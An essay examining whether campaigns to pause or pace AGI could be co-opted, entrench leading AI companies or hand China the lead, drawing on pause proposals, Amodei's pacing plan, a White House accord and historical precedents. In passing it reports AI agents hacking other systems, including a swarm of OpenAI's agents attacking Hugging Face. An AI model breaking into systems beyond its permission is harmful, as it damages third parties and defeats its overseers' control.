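# Could a movement to restrain AGI be co-opted, entrenching AI companies or giving China the lead?

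## What campaigners for AI restraint ask for, and the two outcomes feared

Restraint advocacy is public campaigning and lobbying to stop, pause or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Its usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, quotes that definition in his essay Keep the Future Human as evidence that the real prize is replacing workers. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them.

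Campaigners fear that people will lose control of AGI or lose their livelihoods to it, and their most extreme fear is human extinction. They want governments to intervene, and most would like all the leading countries to do so at once. Critics, some of whom share these fears, warn that the campaign could lead to outcomes its supporters don't want, either rules that protect the largest AI companies or a slowdown in the United States alone that lets China lead. How plausible that is depends a good deal on what each group has requested, and the requests differ more than the headlines suggest.

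### Global stops and conditional pauses

A global stop is a verified halt to AI development beyond some level of capability, binding on all leading countries. The grassroots group PauseAI (2024) wants one. In October 2024 it demanded a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. All UN member states would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve or refuse large training runs. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), used over 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) during training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI (2025) later replaced GPT-4 in its demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

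PauseAI says that individual countries, above all the US, should pause right now. But it also says that nobody can expect a country to hold back for long while others carry on, and in its *Theory of Change* it does not expect any single country to pause at all. This is why it wants the treaty.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatories, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify a threshold, an agency or treaty text. It covers superintelligence rather than AGI, so signatories could still support nearly every AI product now on sale.

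The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the most detailed proposal. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty between the US and China, which other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the two governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put inspectors on site for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. The signatories would also restrict some research, because better training methods reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous system. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, they could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes against it.

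That ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would forbid new training above a tenth of the scale that companies had already reached. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the earliest being GPT-4. The scholarly version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, promises that people would keep access to current, safe applications. MIRI imagines governments starting with a joint pledge against AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then setting up secure channels and advance notice of major training runs, and only after that negotiating limits.

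A conditional pause is an agreement to halt AI development later if a set condition is met. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would trigger a pause when AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, judge that the risks have become unacceptable. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed that AI companies agree among themselves to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

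Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to this position in June 2026. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and that a real pause would need companies in several countries to stop together under rules everyone could verify. The Geo News headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), is much stronger than the sentence quoted beneath it.

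### Pacing, and who has endorsed it

Pacing means slowing AI development, without halting it, so that safety work keeps up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more precisely, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a stated level of capability. Neither definition specifies what a legislator should put in a bill. Leicht (November 2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", and that as a result opponents attack plans nobody holds and supporters claim benefits that might never arrive.

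On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", with the automation of AI research especially in mind. As Nolan (2026) correctly reported at the time in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks this distinction made the letter work, because people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come.

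It also means that the signatures cannot all be counted as support for restraint. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google believed deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. The signatories were also not representative of the industry. By a count that thezvi reproduced, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, although they included many of the most senior people. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

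Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with employee-like access, a permanent place inside the company to check its safety practices and report incidents.
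2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Their presence does not slow development by itself, though it would let outsiders check a later promise to slow down. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. So he uses some of PauseAI's language and shares some of its fears, but does not support its demand for a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since added principles for legislation.

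His rivals replied within a day or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. The newsletter writer Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of this commits the companies to slower progress, and neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

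Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* explains the gap between what AI companies say and what they do as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to go first without assurance that the others won't exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay.

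### How the campaign could end up protecting the companies

The fear of entrenchment rests on four premises, and each matters only if the ones above it hold.

1. The campaign raises the demand for rules among voters and legislators.
2. Legislators act, and the largest AI companies shape what they write.
3. The rules cost newcomers more than they cost the companies already ahead.
4. The advantage lasts.

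Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is mostly concerned with the companies' influence over the rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, and he wants regulation. But he objects to the proposal coming from Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, offered to help set the speed limit. Some White House officials and competitors had gone further in June and accused Anthropic of using safety as cover for slowing its rivals. Amodei says one merit of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". Readers could take that as reassurance to competitors or as a reason for suspicion, and the sentence alone does not settle which.

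Any of the four premises can fail. The demand for rules may come from events rather than from campaigners. Legislators may do nothing, and President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Companies may use their influence to block a rule instead of drafting it. The rule may apply only to the very largest developers, so that the burden falls on the leaders. And a company may lose the advantage a law gives it if the law is repealed or a rival finds a cheaper method.

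Critics tend to conflate three things that can go wrong on this path. Co-optation means absorbing a movement's people, language or support without granting what it asked for. In his reply, Musk endorsed the call to slow down and then predicted that research would not slow. That would be co-optation if campaigners counted him as an ally and eased off. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A legislature that dropped the audits from a safety bill to suit the company would be an example of capture.

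Entrenchment is a lasting gain in market or political power for companies already ahead, from some cause other than better products. It can happen without any company lobbying for it, so a campaigner who watches only for lobbyists would miss some cases. For example, if MIRI got everything it wanted, the owners of today's large models might go on selling them under its ceiling while no newcomer could legally train a competitor. The ceiling would also forbid the leaders' own next models, so their investors would be unlikely to welcome it. A company can also take over a movement's language without any law passing.

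### How the campaign could end up helping China

The other fear has its own sequence.

1. Campaigners seek a global stop.
2. They win a stop or a slowdown only in the United States.
3. Chinese developers continue at much the same speed.
4. The American slowdown outlasts the American lead, and China goes ahead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summed up most of this in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He didn't mention the length of the lead, which is the number of months a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. If the lead is nine months and the follower's pace doesn't change, the leader would still be ahead after a three-month delay but not after a three-year one.

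Whether the sequence starts depends on the group. PauseAI wants the US to pause at once, which makes a US-only outcome easier to imagine, whereas MIRI's draft would bind both the US and China from the day it took effect. The July signatories asked for an international effort but not for a stop. The US government may then refuse everything, as Trump did in answer to Amodei, or it may get an agreement. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group who helped to write the proposal, claims that a worldwide pause on frontier training could last a decade or more if factories switched to chips that run approved models but cannot practically train new ones. That claim is about technical feasibility and gives little reason to expect that the two governments would agree. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's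 essay as an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

The premise about China's speed is weaker than it looks, because companies that are behind can learn from the leaders' published methods, steal their algorithms, or train models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Lifland and colleagues argue that a US-only slowdown would therefore slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil or steal. I expect some effect of this kind, but the argument doesn't establish how large it would be. Even if a Chinese company lost half the progress it gets from American work, it would still gain on an American company that had stopped.

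The two fears are also in tension. A rule mild enough to suit the large American companies would probably let them keep their lead over China, and a rule strict enough to end that lead is hard to see as protecting them. Both outcomes could happen if a freeze fixed the ranking of companies within the US while Chinese developers overtook them all, but a critic who raises both fears should specify which rule would have that effect.

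### What a complete chain would still leave open

Several premises are less likely to all be true than people tend to feel. If someone gives each of four premises a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. That is still a serious risk when the stakes are high, and partial versions of each outcome would also do some harm.

Even if all four premises are true, that does not show that campaigning was a mistake. Judging that requires a comparison with the no-advocacy baseline, which is what would probably happen if nobody campaigned for restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of lasting entrenchment is 60% with the campaign and 50% without it. The campaign would then have added ten percentage points, which would have to be weighed against its effect on the chance of a catastrophe. If the chance of entrenchment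 were 50% either way, the campaign would have added nothing to it, even if events had followed the four premises exactly.

Even without a campaign for restraint, AI companies could become entrenched and the US could lose its lead to China. Alberto thinks two American companies already dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. This concentration arose without any law limiting the companies' pace. Chinese companies can distil and steal from American models, and faster American progress gives them better models to copy.

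It is also hard to say how much campaigners contributed to the present mood. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which was campaigning. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His account doesn't settle the question, because a chief executive has little reason to credit people who want his company to stop, and years of campaigning may have made it easier for him to say "slow down" in public. But if he is right, much of the pressure for rules would have arisen without campaigners, and the companies would have been in a position to shape those rules.

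## How a movement's demand can be turned to other ends

Sociologists and economists studied how campaigns lose control of their demands long before anyone campaigned about AI. Philip Selznick gave co-optation its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in part of the rural South. He defined co-optation as absorbing "new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence.

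Selznick thought this could happen in two ways. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders visible seats and a share of the blame but keeps the decisions for itself. In informal co-optation, it quietly gives real power to a group strong enough to damage it. The TVA did both. It advertised its partnership with ordinary farmers, who had little say, and it let the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau, who spoke for better-off farmers, run its farm programme. The colleges and the Bureau then drew the TVA into fights with other New Deal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. So a campaigner who accepts a seat on a government panel might have little influence or might change what the government does. A good test is whether the seat comes with any power to block a decision.

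For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He sorted them into four outcomes based on whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained what the group had sought.

| | People gained what the group sought | They did not |
|---|---|---|
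| Opponents accepted the group | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5) |
| Opponents did not accept it | Pre-emption (6) | Collapse (22) |

Co-optation in Gamson's sense, where a group gains recognition but no results, was the rarest outcome among the groups he studied. Those groups were mostly unions, reformers and radicals from an earlier era, so the proportions are a poor forecast for AI campaigns. But they give AI campaigners reason to worry about being ignored at least as much as about being co-opted. It is also easy to overlook pre-emption, where a government grants part of what a group wants but refuses to deal with the group, which then can't negotiate for the rest.

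In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can give companies subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and companies can offer politicians votes and money in return. Each company has a great deal at stake in a rule about its own business, but most voters have too little at stake to read it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since Congress created the board in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for trucks where more farmers owned them, and where railway hauls were too long for trucks to compete.

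Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how sincere people come to support such rules. His article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the legal shops are closed. The two groups never have to meet. Baptists give politicians an argument they can repeat in public, while bootleggers help more quietly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Even if he was right about who stood to profit, the rules could still be worth having, just as the Sunday laws presumably led some people to drink less.

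A campaign can go wrong in two quite different ways. Authorities may absorb the movement but give it little, as Selznick and Gamson describe, or the movement may win and companies may profit from its victory, as Stigler and Yandle describe.

### The steps, and what an observer would see

None of these writers set out a full sequence, but their accounts fit together into five steps.

1. Someone rewords the demand. A word with a clear test, such as "halt", gives way to one that nearly everybody can accept. An observer can compare the campaign's founding text with the phrases that officials and executives use, and check whether the new phrase still specifies who must stop doing what.
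2. Insiders become the spokesmen. Reporters who want someone to explain the case for restraint ring up a chief executive. The evidence is in witness lists, newspaper quotations and the guest lists of official meetings.
3. Drafting passes to those with expertise, many of whom work for the companies. An observer would see company wording in the text, thresholds that move between drafts, and definitions that legislators leave to an industry body.
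4. The government or the companies grant part of the demand, usually the part that costs them least. The test is to list what each party must now do that it wasn't already doing, and what happens if it doesn't.
5. Public pressure falls. Attendance, donations, press coverage and the number of live bills all drop after the concession. Showing this requires figures from before and after.

Successful campaigns go through most of these steps too. Legislators compromise, someone with technical knowledge has to write the technical clauses, and supporters stop campaigning once they have won. Co-optation differs only at the end, when pressure falls although the central demand remains unmet. Treating the first rewording as co-optation will therefore raise many false alarms, but by the time pressure falls it may be too late to respond.

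### What two studies of AI policy found

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts which of these dangers they saw in American AI policy. By the paper's definition, a law is a case of regulatory capture only if it is bad and companies sought it.

The first author held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each 40 minutes to an hour long. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 experts took part. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States but some in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI models at the time.

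Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and duties placed on the businesses that use a model rather than on the company that built it. One pointed to the EU's AI Act, where companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Among the ways companies influence policy, agenda-setting (steering which questions policymakers take up) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured.

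These counts may depend on the table of possible channels that the interviewer showed each expert before asking which ones mattered. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience. The interviews also took place more than two years before the heads of AI companies endorsed pacing, so the experts might answer differently now.

Even so, the result bears on the fear of entrenchment, because only a fairly strict rule would burden newcomers, and these experts mostly expected companies to push for weak ones. A weak law would disappoint campaigners, but they would be to blame only if legislators would otherwise have passed a stronger one. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere. They list Andreessen and his investment firm among the business figures whose accusations seem self-interested.

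In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues reviewed academic work and media reports and identified 27 mechanisms of capture, which they grouped into five categories. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, using 25 to validate the scheme and 75 from Reuters to count how often each mechanism appeared. They marked 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws, such as those on copyright and antitrust. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating.

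The figure of two and a half instances per article measures what journalists report, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Some of the arguments they treat as excuses for capture could also be correct. A company that just wanted fewer rules might appeal to the national interest, but someone who sincerely believed that a slowdown would let China lead would make roughly the same appeal.

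Birhane and colleagues' best evidence about drafting comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped write. The researchers report that the code grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

### Four precedents

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows the risk of concessions that remove only the most visible part of a harm. In the late 1950s, groups such as SANE in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain demanded an end to all nuclear testing, which many members saw as a step towards disarmament. Much of their public support came from fear of fallout, radioactive dust that was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground,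 partly because Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. To get the treaty through the Senate with the military's support, President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground testing programme.

The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than it had before. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how American concern about nuclear weapons faded after 1963 while the superpowers went on developing them. He thought the treaty was one of several causes, along with the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. A complete test ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

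But the treaty was worth having, because it almost ended fallout from the signatories' tests, which was the main fear for most people. Whether this outcome counts as co-optation depends on whether the campaign's aim was to keep fallout out of milk or to end the arms race, and its supporters had never needed to agree on that. AI campaigns have the same problem. People who object to chatbots that harm children, to job losses and to human extinction can join the same campaign, and a government could satisfy some of them without slowing AI development.

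The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is a closer parallel to a global stop on AGI. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York, and that November voters in eight of the nine states that held referendums on a freeze approved it. By then Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had taken up the cause in Congress. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but only after opponents had added an amendment under which the freeze would lapse if arms reductions didn't follow within a reasonable time. Within three weeks the House also voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

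All five steps are easy to find in the freeze campaign. Forsberg's demand to halt the arms race became a resolution that members of Congress could vote for while also funding missiles. President Reagan said he wanted reductions, which sounded better than a freeze and committed him to less in the short run. The freeze never became policy. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) describes how Washington politicians took over the campaign's issue and softened it while the movement lost momentum.

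In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Some historians credit the peace movement with helping to change Reagan's tone, while others give nearly all the credit to Gorbachev. If the movement did help, it contributed to one of the largest disarmament agreements of the century even though it had looked thoroughly co-opted in 1984.

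In the tobacco case, a large company helped design the law. American health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no power to do so. Philip Morris, which sold about half the country's cigarettes, supported giving it that power and negotiated the terms with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its smaller rivals called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied the company's internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), concluded that the company hoped to look legitimate and responsible and to improve its position in lawsuits.

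The law Congress passed in 2009 let the FDA control ingredients, restrict marketing and keep new products off the market, but did not let it ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Congress banned fruit and sweet flavours at once and left menthol, by far the most popular flavour, for further study. The FDA didn't propose a menthol ban until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

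Ten years after the law passed, Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market, but that market was shrinking. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 12% in 2021. The law explains only part of that decline, because smoking had been falling for decades and the federal cigarette tax rose sharply in the year the law passed. The health groups also kept campaigning. A campaigner who cared about lung cancer would probably accept this outcome, but one who wanted to break up the cigarette business would not.

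Industry support clearly helped the campaign to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it and the main American industry group accepted international limits. An environmental group's lawsuit was pushing the US government towards rules that might have bound American companies alone, and DuPont thought it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, which was much less than environmentalists wanted.

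The Montreal Protocol required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Without those provisions in view, it looked like a partial concession with heavy industry involvement, and a strict observer would have warned of co-option. In 1990 its members agreed to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to expert panels on which industry engineers kept finding that they could manage without CFCs sooner than expected. UN scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

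An observer therefore can't conclude much from industry support alone. DuPont could profit from the substitutes, so each tightening of the rules enlarged a market it wanted to be in. An AI company that stopped training new models would have only its old ones to sell, and no one has a substitute that would make a halt profitable. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies will support a halt as DuPont supported the rules, though they might support a demand for something they can sell, such as security or testing.

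It also matters whether the concession makes the next one easier. The Montreal Protocol's members had a timetable for revisiting the subject and a simple way to act on what they learned. The test-ban treaty's preamble mentioned a complete ban as a goal but set no deadline. The tobacco law falls between the two, since it gave an agency power to do more but left later governments free not to use it. All four cases are famous, and forgotten campaigns may have gone differently.

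### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay on pacing, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes most of it. There are four layers of control:

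1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), particularly in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

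The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord is voluntary. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, it contains no penalties and no duty to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it has no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports criticism of it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety on their own terms, and Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, pointed out that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls".

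A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticized the pact's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the pact, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Government lawyers strike such words from contracts because no one can show that a company has broken them. According to the official, the pact uses "will" only for the meetings about standards.

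That is slightly too harsh. In the text quoted by The Western Journal, the signatories also say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The commitments have since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor found.

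Campaigners had asked for much more. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition. Earlier in the year, a coalition including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also called for a halt to the race for superintelligence. Its other demands included a reliable off-switch and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm (The News International, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

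In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups praised the administration's efforts and asked it to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Even this very mild request went further on transparency than the accord, which lets companies keep their audits private. The accord also leaves out pacing, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out.

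The rewording, one of the five steps, was unusually literal. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the official reason, that the new term "captures the promise" of the technology. Campaigners had been using the word for a future system they wanted to ban. In official American usage it now covers all AI, including software that sorts a department's mail, so a call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to prohibit all AI. There is no evidence that anyone intended this, and the new usage may not catch on. In one poll, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

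Every signatory of the accord except Trump was a company executive, so the spokesmen were insiders. The same companies are now responsible for drafting the standards, and their regular meetings could bring legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development, according to Crowell & Moring. The concession was partial and took little effort, because many of the companies already had internal safety teams. The signatories did not promise that the companies would go unregulated, although Marcus summarised the deal as "We agree not to be regulated". Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put into law much of what the accord covers.

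Judging by reported crowd sizes, street protests did not shrink in the two months that followed. On 17 September, before the accord, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen outside OpenAI's offices on 20 October, as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses. On 14 November about 150 people protested in San Francisco, and the organisers had announced rallies in some 20 cities around the world. Later that month, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of marchers in London, where a march in February had drawn more than 300.

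These numbers are small and come from different organisers with different purposes, and a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping gave people a reason to march in November. So the numbers can't establish that the movement grew, but they are some evidence against the idea that the accord led people to stop protesting.

The demands didn't soften either. The November protesters wanted a treaty between the US and China to prohibit superintelligence. One of them, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said that if only the US slowed down, China would take the lead, according to the AFP report in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. Critics of the movement give much the same reason for opposing it.

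A new campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, also appeared within about a week of the signing. It asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". YouTube creators lead the campaign, which claims they have more than 300 million subscribers combined. *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, warns that this figure can count the same person many times and that subscribers have not necessarily signed anything. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, has promised to deliver the signatures to legislators in Washington and Brussels. The center's newsletter announced the campaign in the same issue as the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

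Legislators also kept working. California enacted laws in October setting up a way to validate AI auditors, and Illinois already required safety audits. In the last comparable bargain, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reporting followed, as Crowell & Moring describe. Those laws came after models had grown much more powerful and agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the commitments may have delayed legislation without preventing it. Pressure in the autumn of 2026 might also have risen faster without the accord.

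In Gamson's terms, the accord looks most like an attempt at pre-emption. The companies promised only a little of what some campaigners wanted, and the government did not treat any campaign group as a party to the deal. Campaign groups may gain recognition next. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to consult public interest and religious groups as well as the companies and report within 120 days. Selznick would have asked whether those groups could change the report or would only be listed as consulted.

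## Judging whether the companies' calls for restraint are self-serving

The best-known critic of the companies' motives is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's adviser on AI and now chairs his council of science advisers. In May 2025 he said on his podcast that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was hyping such worries in pursuit of "an agenda", according to quotations in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) also reports his claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

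Sacks made his fullest statement on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces it. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they could slow the frontier just by slowing down themselves. He therefore saw no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce), or to create an approval process that would override lawsuits over harmful products. He also objected to giving a policing role to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because he thought it too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. He would support the two companies if they slowed down without demanding anything, but if they insisted on their preferred rules first, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture.

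A joint slowdown could save the companies money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that they lose money largely because each must keep spending on training to keep up with the others, and an agreement would let them all spend less without fear that a bolder rival would overtake them. It compares pacing to the trade associations that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Depression. Amodei asked only for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety conversations. But the second of his three steps includes limits on the rate of progress, and antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of agreement between competitors. Large companies also find rules easier to comply with than small ones do. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) recalls that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook admitted this in 2018.

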